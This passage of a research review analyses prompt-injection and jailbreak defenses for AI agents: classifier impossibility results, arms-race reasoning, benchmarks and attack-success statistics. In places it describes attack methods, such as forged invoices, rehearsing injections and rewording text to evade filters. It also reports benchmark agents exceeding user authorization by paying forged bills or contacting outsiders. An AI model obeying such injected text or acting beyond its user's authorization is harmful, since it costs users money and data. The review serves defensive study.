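1. The model can't always work out where a piece of text came from. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the least possible error in guessing the source from the model's internal representation is ½(1 − TV). Here TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two kinds of text produce the same distribution of representations and 1 if the distributions never overlap.
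2. Untrusted text affects the model's control decisions, because a useful model has to take account of what it reads.
3. Training covers a finite number of texts, but there are endless ways to encode the same meaning, so training can't guarantee that the model will treat them all alike.

The least possible error is again the average of min(*q*, 1 − *q*), where *q* is now the chance that the text is untrusted.

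As Pant and colleagues acknowledge, their theorem rules out a guarantee but not a low error rate. Yet in the last step of their proof, they show that training can't certify the model's behavior on a new encoding, and then conclude that the model behaves wrongly on it. A model can behave correctly on an input even when nobody can guarantee that it will. In their experiment, two small models refused all five attacks, although the attacks changed the length and wording of the answers.

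The overlap of trusted and untrusted text inside the model is also partly an assumption. Pant and colleagues measured the distance between the distributions of the two kinds of text at several layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and interpret the results as a sign of overlap. But two distributions can be close by this measure without overlapping at all.

The theorem has fairly little bearing on input classifiers. A classifier that inspects tool results has to tell attacks from honest text, but it doesn't have to guess where the text came from, because the surrounding software already identifies it as untrusted. The limit on what training can guarantee still applies. But even a model that satisfied the requirement perfectly could pay the refund requested in the forged email, since that email has the same encoding and meaning as the genuine one.

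Pant and colleagues exempt systems that enforce a separation by design. These include models that process trusted and untrusted text through separate encoders, models that restrict which parts of the text can influence each other, and systems in which software outside the model allows or blocks tool calls.

### Filters that are much weaker than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, studied filters that inspect users' prompts before they reach a language model and try to stop those that would produce harmful output. They proved that for some models, an attacker can easily write harmful prompts that no filter running much faster than the model can distinguish from innocent ones. Unlike the forged refund, these prompts contain the information needed to recognise them as harmful, but the filter can't do enough computation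 to extract it.

The theorem assumes that certain cryptographic calculations take a long time even when many processors share the work. It also requires innocent prompts to be varied enough that harmful ones can be hidden among them. Most importantly, it proves that such models exist but doesn't show that any model in use today is one of them. Ball and colleagues constructed a special model for the proof and concede that its behavior may be contrived. But they argue that cryptographic weaknesses that once looked artificial have repeatedly led to real attacks, such as the theft of over $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016.

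Popular accounts can make the result sound broader than it is. The title of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) leaves out all of these conditions.

The theorem also concerns prompts that ask for harmful output, so it applies more directly to jailbreaking than to indirect prompt injection. The speed gap it requires between the classifier and the agent's model is realistic for Prompt Guard 2, which is tiny compared with the models that run most agents. It is less realistic for prompted classifiers, which can be much closer in size to the agent's model.

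A developer could close the gap by using a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues object that the developer would then have to make sure the filter was aligned. This is a strong objection in their setting, where nobody trusts the model. In the usual threat model for prompt injection, the developer trusts the model but not the text it reads, so a second copy of the model could do the filtering. That would be slow and expensive, and a malicious text might mislead the copy too.

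### How low the error can go

None of these theorems establishes how often a classifier must fail in practice. Many attacks are easy to spot. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian asked Llama 3.3 70B to summarize emails and flag anything suspicious, and it flagged 89.8% of 4,300 injections that people had written for LLMail-Inject, a public contest.

A defender can also stop ambiguous attacks by blocking every text that resembles them, but this blocks legitimate text too. How much that matters depends on the agent's job. A filter that removes every request for payment does little harm to an agent that only summarizes mail, but it would leave an agent that processes invoices unable to do its job.

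*ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of tasks in which the agent has to act on what it reads. For example, a user asks the agent to pay the latest electricity bill but doesn't give the amount or the account. The benchmark's 320 attacks fit the surrounding material, as when a note on the bill adds a service charge payable to someone else. Attacks succeeded 28.8% of the time against an undefended agent and 12.8% of the time with PIGuard in place.

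A classifier that looks only for injected instructions more than halved the success rate, even for attacks written to blend in. About one attempt in eight still succeeded, which is high for an agent that pays bills, and the attackers had not revised their texts to get past the classifier. The classifier also blocked at least one action in 20% of the runs that contained no attack.

### Giving the classifier more than the text

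*q* depends on the information the classifier receives. Extra information can reduce the minimum possible error only if it distinguishes cases that looked the same without it.

The user's request is the easiest context to give a classifier. If the user asked only for a summary, the agent shouldn't make a payment, even if the department head did approve a refund. But the request doesn't help the classifier tell a genuine approval email from a forged one when the user has asked the agent to process refunds.

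Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, built a classifier that takes the user's request into account. For each sentence in a tool result, it compares an embedding of the request followed by the whole result with an embedding of the same text without that sentence. The difference represents what the sentence adds in context. A small neural network scores the sentence using this difference and an embedding of the sentence alone, and the system deletes sentences that score as malicious. On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o mini as the agent's model, the success rate of static attacks fell from 59.6% to 0.0%. Adaptive attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time, compared with 26.7% for PIGuard, which had also scored 0.0% on static attacks.

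The request may account for only a small part of this. When Liu and colleagues removed it from the classifier's input, the results on AgentDojo changed little. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more complex tasks, static ASR rose from 3.5% to 7.9%, and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 36.7% to 28.3%. But adaptive ASR fell from 8.6% to 7.5%, because the classifier deleted more text of every kind. Including the request seems to help the classifier keep useful text at least as much as it helps it catch attacks.

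A model can have the request available and still not use it well. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave their paired emails to Llama 3.3 70B together with requests that authorized only reading. It replied anyway in 54.0% of cases when the email claimed authority and in 49.8% when it didn't. The version trained with SecAlign to resist injection replied in 88.2% and 85.1% of cases, respectively. The false claims of authority made only a small difference, so the main problem was that the models disregarded the limit in the request.

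A sender's past requests can show what they are normally allowed to ask for. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 300 scenarios in which a user let an agent handle one type of request from a particular person, who then asked for something else. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of these requests without any history, and 7.0% after seeing one to ten legitimate requests. The rate fell less for other models, from 32.2% to 24.2% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 36.2% to 24.5% for GPT-5.4. The test didn't include an attacker, and a patient attacker could build up a history of legitimate requests before making a harmful one. A record of past refunds also can't establish whether the department head approved a new one.

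An agent can check a claim against other evidence it has collected, as Weng and colleagues' ARGUS defense does. ARGUS records which texts led the agent to which actions. Before a payment or any other action that changes something, it traces each detail back to its source, then checks whether text it treats as sound supports the action and whether the action still fits the user's task. This reduced the attack success rate on their benchmark from 28.8% to 3.8%. The rate rose to 5.9% after the attack writers revised their attacks with full knowledge of the defense and of how it had blocked each one. This was a fairly mild test, because only one final version of each attack counted.

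One of the revised attacks that succeeded used a forged invoice. The agent had no other evidence of where the money should go, so its payment followed correctly from a false invoice, which is the refund problem in a working system. Weng and colleagues conclude that checks on an agent's reasoning need support from signed records and ways to authenticate their source.

Verifying the sender's identity separates many forgeries from genuine messages. If the department head signs approvals with a cryptographic key that the fraudster doesn't have, the two refund emails no longer look the same. But a signature doesn't show that a message is true. Someone may have stolen the key, or an employee may have forwarded a false invoice without knowing it was false.

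A genuine sender may also ask for more than the user has authorized. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested 100 cases in which a colleague's email combined an authorized request with an unauthorized one to contact an outsider. GPT-5.2 contacted the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user explicitly said that outside communication needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Verifying the colleague's identity would not have prevented any of these errors, because the colleague was genuine.

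For this reason, proof of authority has to cover the specific action. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) proposes proofs that apply only to a particular agent, request, context and policy. An attacker could use a valid proof to authorize an action that nobody intended if it weren't tied to the request, and a different agent could reuse it if it weren't tied to the original agent.

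Systems also have to keep track of which claims they have not verified. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) measures how a monitor's decisions change if a claim of authorization loses its "unverified" label as agents pass it to one another.

Asking the user would settle many of the remaining cases, though each question makes the agent less autonomous. If the department head has signed an approval for this refund, specifying the account and amount, ordinary software can check the payment against the approval without relying on the wording of the email.

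## What makes a defense part of an arms race

A classifier that makes as few errors as possible on today's mail can still fail once attackers write different mail. In an arms race, each side's gain lasts only until the other responds. A developer trains a classifier to catch the attacks in circulation, attackers find wording that gets past it, the developer retrains it, and the attackers look for new wording. People who call input classifiers provisional usually have this cycle in mind.

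### Arms races and ordinary imperfection

A defense is part of an arms race when the threat changes in response to it. A smoke detector isn't in one, even if it misses 2% of fires. It will probably miss about 2% next year too, because fires don't adapt to smoke detectors. A classifier that misses 2% of attacks is less predictable, because an attacker who finds one of the texts it misses can send that text to everyone. The miss rate can then rise to nearly 100% with no change to the classifier.

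Some failures come from the way people run a defense. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's classifiers for bioweapons content were off during 133 million exchanges with contractors. No attacker caused this failure, and turning the classifiers on would fix it.

An error rate is enough to judge a smoke detector, but judging a defense in an arms race also requires knowing how quickly attackers find a way past it and how quickly the defender can respond.

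### The argument in four premises

The argument that input classifiers are in an arms race has four premises:

1. The classifier's verdict depends on features of the text that the attacker controls.
2. The attacker can change those features without spoiling the attack.
3. The attacker acts after the developer has fixed the defense, and sees some sign of whether an attempt worked.
4. An update to the classifier covers only attacks like those the developer has already seen.

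If premises 1 to 3 hold, a persistent attacker can expect to get past any given version of the classifier. If premise 4 also holds, the contest repeats. Otherwise, one good update could end it.

Premise 1 is true almost by definition for a classifier that reads only the text. It is weaker for a classifier that also uses information an attacker can't write, such as the user's request. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this idea in RETA, a defense that trains the agent to check that each action follows from the request (*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*). The same check would not stop a jailbreak, because the attacker writes the request in a jailbreak.

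Rewording an attack usually weakens it. In Biswas's tests, the paraphrases that got past classifiers were also less likely to work on the target model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect for jailbreaks. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 32.3% and 49% under two kinds of disguise that attackers had used against Anthropic's classifiers. Someone who needs a long, accurate technical answer could therefore get a much less useful one. The drop in accuracy matters less for an injection that asks for one payment, since the agent only has to get an amount and an account number right. Premise 2 therefore probably holds better for prompt injection than for this kind of jailbreak.

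An attacker can often meet premise 3 by rehearsing. Anyone who subscribes to the same email assistant as the victim can send attacks to their own inbox, watch what the assistant does, and send the victim only the version that worked. An attacker who makes a single attempt on a stranger's inbox without rehearsing doesn't meet the premise.

Premise 4 is the least certain. Some fixes do block a whole class of attacks, as separating commands from data did for SQL injection. For defenses that learn from examples, researchers can test how broadly an update protects against attacks, and the results are mixed.

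### Earlier contests over spam and images

Well before language models became common, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modeled spam filtering as a game in *Adversarial Classification*. Each change to a message carries a penalty for the spammer, who makes the changes only if getting through is worth more than the total penalty. They worked out a spammer's best response to an ordinary filter, then the best filter to use against that spammer. The second filter did better in their experiments, but the calculation assumed that each side knew a great deal about the other.

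In the following decade, much of the research moved to adversarial images, pictures altered slightly so that an image classifier mislabels them. Several groups built detectors for them and reported good results against existing attacks. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, bypassed ten of these detectors, largely by searching for alterations that fooled both the image classifier and the detector at once.

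*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on hiding gradients, which an attacker uses to work out how to change each pixel. The paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The other two defenses, which trained the image classifier on adversarial images, resisted attack better.

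By 2020, researchers often tested their own defenses against adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still got past all thirteen defenses they studied. They tailored their attacks to each defense because no single method would have been enough.

These results give researchers reason to test defenses more carefully, but they don't show how long a deployed filter would last. The attackers usually had full access to the defense and could change pixels by amounts too small to see, which isn't possible with words. But a language model can now write hundreds of fluent variations of a message, which makes it much easier to search for wording that gets past a filter than it was in 2020.

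### Retraining on captured attacks

Developers commonly update a defense by collecting attacks that worked and training on them. In two papers, He and colleagues tested this method by retraining the agent's own model rather than a separate classifier, so the results are only indirect evidence about classifiers.

In the RETA paper, He and colleagues used an automated attacker called RL-Hammer to generate injections, then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the successful ones together with static attacks. The average success rate of static attacks left out of the training fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, so the training carried over to some extent. But the success rate of one of those attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. An attacker that could search for new wording still succeeded 40.0% of the time, down from 57.5%. The share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell, from 61.9% to 49.5%.

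*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a separate paper from November, develops the same approach. It compares two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, as sources of training material. Each attacked Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

They then trained a copy of the model on each collection and tested the copies on 40 AgentDojo tasks, using three unfamiliar attacks. One attack was static, and the other two could try about 250 versions of an injection on each task. For each copy, the table gives the success rate of the most successful attack. It covers two models, two training methods, and a third collection from PIPETTE's own automated attacker. Reinforcement learning rewards the agent for finishing the user's task without obeying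 the injection, while supervised fine-tuning trains it to repeat what it did when there was no attack.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's collection | PISmith's collection | PIPETTE's collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
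| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker defense in three of the four settings, but this is weak evidence of a general pattern. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* points out that the widest gap is 19 hijacked tasks against 11. Simple attacks had already beaten the unprotected Qwen3-4B on all 40 tasks. In the other three settings, the two collections differ by only one or two tasks. PIPETTE's collection was the largest of the three for both models, and it gave the strongest defense every time. A large collection does not guarantee a good defense, but there is little reason to think that size itself does harm.

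He et al. suspect that the variety of attacks matters more than their number. An automated attacker earns a reward for every success, so it tends to keep using any trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished. PISmith and RL-Hammer both discourage repetition by measuring differences in the text, but RL-Hammer's developers reported that it produced these differences by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant words.

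PIPETTE uses a language model to describe how each successful injection works, and gives its attacker an extra reward for methods that earlier injections don't explain. He and colleagues also scored, from 0 to 1, how well each attacker's collection of injections explained an unfamiliar family of attacks. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's collection leveled off at about 0.20, PISmith's stagnated or drifted down, and PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. A language model assigned these scores, and He and colleagues have not checked them against human judgment.

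The full PIPETTE defense also trains the agent to check whether each planned action serves the user's request. Static attacks on AgentDojo then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against both small models. Persistent attackers did better on the 40 hard tasks, where the more successful of the two searches succeeded 2.5% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B (17.5% without PIPETTE), 5% against Qwen3.6-27B (70% without) and 10% against GPT-OSS-20B (92.5% without). The attacker was a small model with no instructions about PIPETTE, so a stronger one might well do better. Broad training can evidently protect against attacks the developer hasn't seen, though not all of them, which counts against a strict reading of premise 4.

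### How fast each side moves

Defenders can also respond, and nothing in the four premises requires attackers to be ahead most of the time. Suppose attackers take 30 days to find a way past each new version of a classifier, and the developer takes 10 days to notice and patch it. Each cycle lasts 40 days, and the system is exposed for 10 of them, or a quarter of the time. If *F* is the average time to find a bypass and *P* the average time to patch it, the share of time exposed is

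*P* / (*F* + *P*)

The numbers are only illustrative. The formula assumes that attackers start on each new version immediately and that every patch works.

Patching within a day would cut the exposure to 1/31, or about 3%. If automation cut the attackers' search to 3 days, it would rise to 10/13, or about 77%. If both sides became ten times faster, the system would still be exposed a quarter of the time, but attackers would find about 91 bypasses a year instead of 9. The formula also doesn't measure damage, since an attacker might rob one account or thousands in ten days of exposure.

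*P* includes the time it takes to notice a bypass. If the attack goes unnoticed for 20 days before a 10-day repair begins, the system is exposed half the time. Prompt injection may take especially long to notice, because a payment made on an attacker's instructions can look like any other payment.

Monitoring can shorten this delay. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic has Claude briefly assess the safety of a conversation after each response. At a 1% false positive rate, these assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Zhang and colleagues report that the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed and helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. The method detects people misusing Claude rather than planted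 text, but a provider could monitor agents in a similar way.

Attackers may be getting faster too. When its models find a serious flaw in software, Anthropic will soon give the maker 30 days instead of 90 to fix it before publishing it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. One reason is that if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. The same may be true of ways to get past a classifier, in which case *F* would depend on whichever attacker found one first.

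### Defenses that update themselves

Two recent systems try to reduce the repair time by automating the update. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, August 2026) introduced HARD, which rewrites the software around an agent's model. HARD runs attacks against the agent and collects the failures. One language model identifies the part of the defense responsible for each failure, and another revises that part. On separate test cases, static indirect injections succeeded 1.0% of the time.

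*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, September 2026) describes a defense that builds up a library of written rules. After each task, a judge model reviews what the agent did. If the agent caused harm, the system turns the failure into a rule about what to check next time, and it adds the most relevant rules to the agent's instructions on later tasks. With DeepSeek V4 Flash as the agent's model, the success rate of AgentDojo's static attacks fell from 49.0% to 0.42%, and the agent completed as many ordinary tasks as before. The library started empty, so rules drawn from a few failures must have stopped nearly all the later attacks, which is easier when a benchmark keeps using similar attacks.

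Both teams also tested attackers that revised their prompts in response to the defense. Le and colleagues found that the success rates of two adaptive jailbreaks fell from 98.0% to 17.8% and from 50.0% to 7.8%. Ruan and colleagues report that HARD did better than handwritten defenses. But the attackers in these adaptive tests typed their prompts directly to the agent, so the tests don't show how either system would perform against someone who keeps revising text planted in an email or web page.

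Learning from failure also requires some attacks to succeed first, either in the developer's own tests or against real users. The judge then has to detect the failure, and in Le and colleagues' experiments the judge was the same model as the agent. An attack subtle enough to mislead the agent might also mislead the judge, and the system would then learn nothing from it. Le and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers planted false experiences in the memory of self-improving agents, so the update process may also become a target.

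### Spam filtering that works well enough

Spam filtering has been an arms race for decades. Spammers keep changing their messages, yet most people find email usable. Google said in 2019 that Gmail was blocking more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware.

Spam filters rely partly on evidence that spammers can't easily rewrite, such as the reputation of the sending server and the number of recipients who report a message. Those reports also give the provider a steady supply of new examples of spam, often within hours of a campaign starting.

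The economics of spam also help the defender. For *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues infiltrated a network of hijacked computers and followed a campaign of about 350 million emails advertising a pharmacy. The emails led to 28 attempted purchases. With returns this low, even a modest increase in the cost of reaching people can make a campaign unprofitable. A message that gets through usually wastes only a few seconds of its reader's time.

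Some prompt injection resembles spam, for example when an attacker puts the same text on thousands of web pages. A classifier could be useful there even if attackers sometimes beat it. An attack on one company's payment agent is much less like spam. The attacker sends few messages, so defenders have few reports to learn from, and a single success may be worth thousands of dollars.

### Constitutional Classifiers

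Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are probably the best evidence that classifiers can withstand determined attackers. They protect against jailbreaks, chiefly attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic writes plain-language rules for what is allowed, has a model generate examples of permitted and forbidden content, and trains the classifiers on those examples. When a new kind of attack appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new examples, so an update can cover far more than the attacks Anthropic has collected.

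Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first generation of classifiers reduced the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic then invited the public to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one strategy that would get detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. The 339 participants who passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

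Anthropic acknowledges that the contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions in practice. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout the contest, although in normal use it could investigate suspicious accounts and update its defenses.

Cunningham and colleagues later found that attackers could exploit the first generation of classifiers because it evaluated prompts and answers separately. The second generation evaluates them together. A lightweight check on the model's internal activity screens every conversation and sends suspicious ones to a more powerful classifier. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this adds only about 1% to the compute needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the original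 system. In a month of ordinary traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the new system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which Cunningham and colleagues define as an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions. Against the earlier design, testers had found 13 in 695,000 attempts. The improvement is plausible, but a rate based on one success is uncertain. At the earlier rate, testers would have found an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts and, if the attempts were independent, would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

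Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in these tests, although outside experts found some for an intermediate version after substantial effort. More recently, SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that someone claimed to have jailbroken Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 soon after its launch, and that Anthropic denied the claim. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a jailbreak in its most severe category.

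This record shows that a well-funded developer can make a classifier hard to beat and keep improving it. Prompt injection is harder to defend against. A classifier can detect instructions for making a weapon by their content, because they are dangerous whoever asks for them, and disguising them tends to make the model's answers worse. A request like the forged refund may contain nothing to detect. Also, by Anthropic's main measure, a classifier fails when an attack works on most or all of a set of questions, while a thief needs only one payment.

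Cybersecurity is closer to prompt injection in this respect. The same request to break into a computer system may come from a criminal or from a tester the owner has hired. Anthropic says the two differ in who is doing the work and under what authorization. Fable 5's classifiers therefore have a wide safety margin, meaning they block many harmless requests to catch more harmful ones.

Anthropic now also verifies some users' identities and relaxes the blocks for them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 made five attempts at each of ten hacking challenges. Under the safeguards for ordinary users, the classifiers blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under the safeguards for approved security testers, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. The challenges were the same, so the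 difference came from what Anthropic knew about the user.

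## What an attack success rate measures

Anthropic has reported attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.5 as low as 1.4% and as high as 63.0%, from two tests that each gave the attacker 100 attempts. The 1.4% is the share of individual attempts that worked in Anthropic's own test of browser agents with improved safeguards. The 63.0% is the chance that at least one of the 100 attempts works, as measured in a test by the security company Gray Swan.

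Both figures can be right because they measure different things. An ASR depends on which attacks the testers tried, which model they attacked, what defenses it had, how many tries the attacker had and what counted as a success. Changing any of these can greatly change the rate.

### How the figure depends on the test

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports test results on a Gray Swan benchmark of indirect prompt injections. The attacks come from a contest in which participants tried to make leading models leak private data, destroy files or move money in 28 scenarios. The benchmark contains 1,130 of these attacks, chosen because they worked well across several models. Against Opus 5, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time.

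The test uses attacks that work on several models, so it is harder than a random sample of attacks from the contest. But the contest took place before Opus 5 came out, so these are static attacks that nobody tuned to it. Anthropic warns that the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is not directly comparable, because contestants did attack that model. The comparison with other companies' models is also uneven, because Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and the others through public services that may have had some.

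An attack success rate can depend more on the type of agent than on the model. VentureBeat reports that one kind of attack failed against Claude Opus 4.6 in all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

Even the ranking of models can reverse from one test to another. On the Gray Swan benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.6% of the time against Claude Mythos 5 and 5.9% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5. In Anthropic's browser test, 29.7% of attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5. The small Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's best models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, but did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better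 at ignoring hidden commands* (2026).

TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Sol, the most capable of the three, did worst, though the gaps are small. But Sol did best on the Gray Swan benchmark, with an attack success rate of 20.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna.

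Extended thinking, Anthropic's term for a setting that lets Claude Opus 4.8 reason at length before it acts, can also change the attack success rate. Turning it off raised the share of successful attempts from 7.03% to 17.44% in the coding test but lowered it from 31.5% to 17.8% in the browser test.

The scoring rule includes the choice of denominator. An agent can't follow an injection it never reads. If it reads the malicious page in 60 of 100 runs and obeys it in 6, the ASR is 10% when only those 60 runs count and 6% when all 100 do. Anthropic counted only the attacks the agent encountered for Opus 4.5, and chose the environments in its later browser test so that the agent always sees the attack. A tester who does neither could report a low rate for an agent that never read most of the attacks.

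### The average attack and the best one

Most published attack success rates (ASRs) are averages over many attacks, but an attacker wants to use the most effective one. Suppose a benchmark contains 100 attacks, of which 99 never work and one works 80% of the time. The mean ASR is 0.8%, but an attacker who knows which attack works will succeed 80% of the time. Even the highest success rate in a benchmark is only a lower limit on the best rate an attacker could achieve, because the attacker can also use attacks that the benchmark doesn't include.

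Averaging over scenarios can hide a weak point in the same way. Anthropic's computer-use test of Opus 5 had 14 scenarios with 200 attempts in each. With extended thinking on and no safeguards, about 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.54%). All of them were in one scenario, so the attacker succeeded about 7.5% of the time there and never in the other 13.

Whether an attacker can pick the weak scenario depends on the threat model. An attacker who wants to rob a particular company is limited to the tasks its agent performs, but one who plants text on public web pages can target whichever task is easiest to hijack and wait for an agent doing it.

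*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) argues that static benchmarks measured resistance to a known set of attacks, but that people read the results as resistance to attackers. Anthropic likewise warns in its card for Opus 5 that fixed datasets can give a false sense of security. However, an attacker has to find the best attack, which usually takes many attempts.

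### Repeated attempts

Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent and *p* stays the same, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

In the Gray Swan test, single attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. The formula predicts a success rate of 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100. The reported rates were 33.6% and 63.0%, which The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* also gives. The formula's prediction is close for 10 attempts but far too high for 100.

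The same thing happens in other tests, as the table shows by comparing the formula's predictions with the reported share of cases in which at least one attempt succeeded. The Claude results are all without additional safeguards, except possibly those for Opus 4.5, where reports differ on whether the test included any.

| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts | Formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
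| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
| Opus 5, browser | 3.70% | 10 | 31% | 8.5% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% | 10 | 98% | 62.8% |

The main reason is probably that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. In the browser test of Opus 5, about 48 of 1,290 attempts succeeded, all in 11 of the 129 scenarios. More than 40% of attempts worked in those 11 scenarios, while all ten attempts failed in each of the other 118. Extra attempts help little in either group, because the attacker has usually already succeeded in the 11 and has little chance in the 118.

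With a different chance *p_i* in each of *n* scenarios, the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds is on average

(1/*n*) Σ_i [1 − (1 − *p_i*)^*k*]

This is never higher than the value the simple formula gives for the average of the *p_i*, because each extra point of *p* adds less to the chance of success than the one before. The two are equal only when every scenario is equally vulnerable or *k* is 1.

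A very crude version of this model reproduces the reported Opus 4.5 figures almost exactly. It assumes that in 63% of cases each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success, and that in the rest no attempt can succeed. The expected success rates are then 4.7% after 1 attempt, 34% after 10 and 63% after 100. If the model is right, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would still succeed in only 63% of cases.

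Narisetty and colleagues interpret the same figures differently, saying that the probability of failure climbs toward certainty as attempts are repeated. They conclude that such a defense reduces incidents but puts no upper limit on them. The three figures don't show whether the rate keeps climbing. If one attempt in 10,000 worked in the seemingly safe cases, the rate after 100 attempts would barely change, but after 10,000 attempts it would be about 86%. The climb toward certainty is therefore a guess, but the conclusion that the test sets no upper limit still holds.

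The formula also doesn't account for learning. An adaptive attacker can raise *p* as the attack goes on, so the success rate could exceed the formula's prediction. Repeating near-copies of one attack has the opposite effect, because the copies tend to fail together.

Outside a test, attempts can also have consequences for the attacker. Anthropic points out that repeated attempts increase the chance of detection. If each failed attempt leads to the attacker being caught with probability *c*, and capture ends the attack, the chance of ever succeeding is

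*p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*c*]

With *p* at 4.7% and *c* at 10%, this is 33%, no matter how persistent the attacker is. The limit does not apply to an attacker who can return under a new name the next day.

### What zero successes can show

Anthropic also ran its browser test with auto mode, its strongest set of safeguards. Professional red-teamers, who are hired to test a system by attacking it, had ten attempts in each of the 129 scenarios. None succeeded against Opus 5. The Decoder's headline was *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

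A simple calculation shows how much a clean result like this can rule out. If a fraction *p* of scenarios were breakable, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent scenarios would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

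Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 0 successes in 129 scenarios, it gives an upper bound of about 2.3%. If attackers could break 2.3% of such scenarios within ten attempts, a test of this size would still show no successes one time in twenty. Anthropic would need about 3,000 scenarios without a success to lower the bound to 0.1%.

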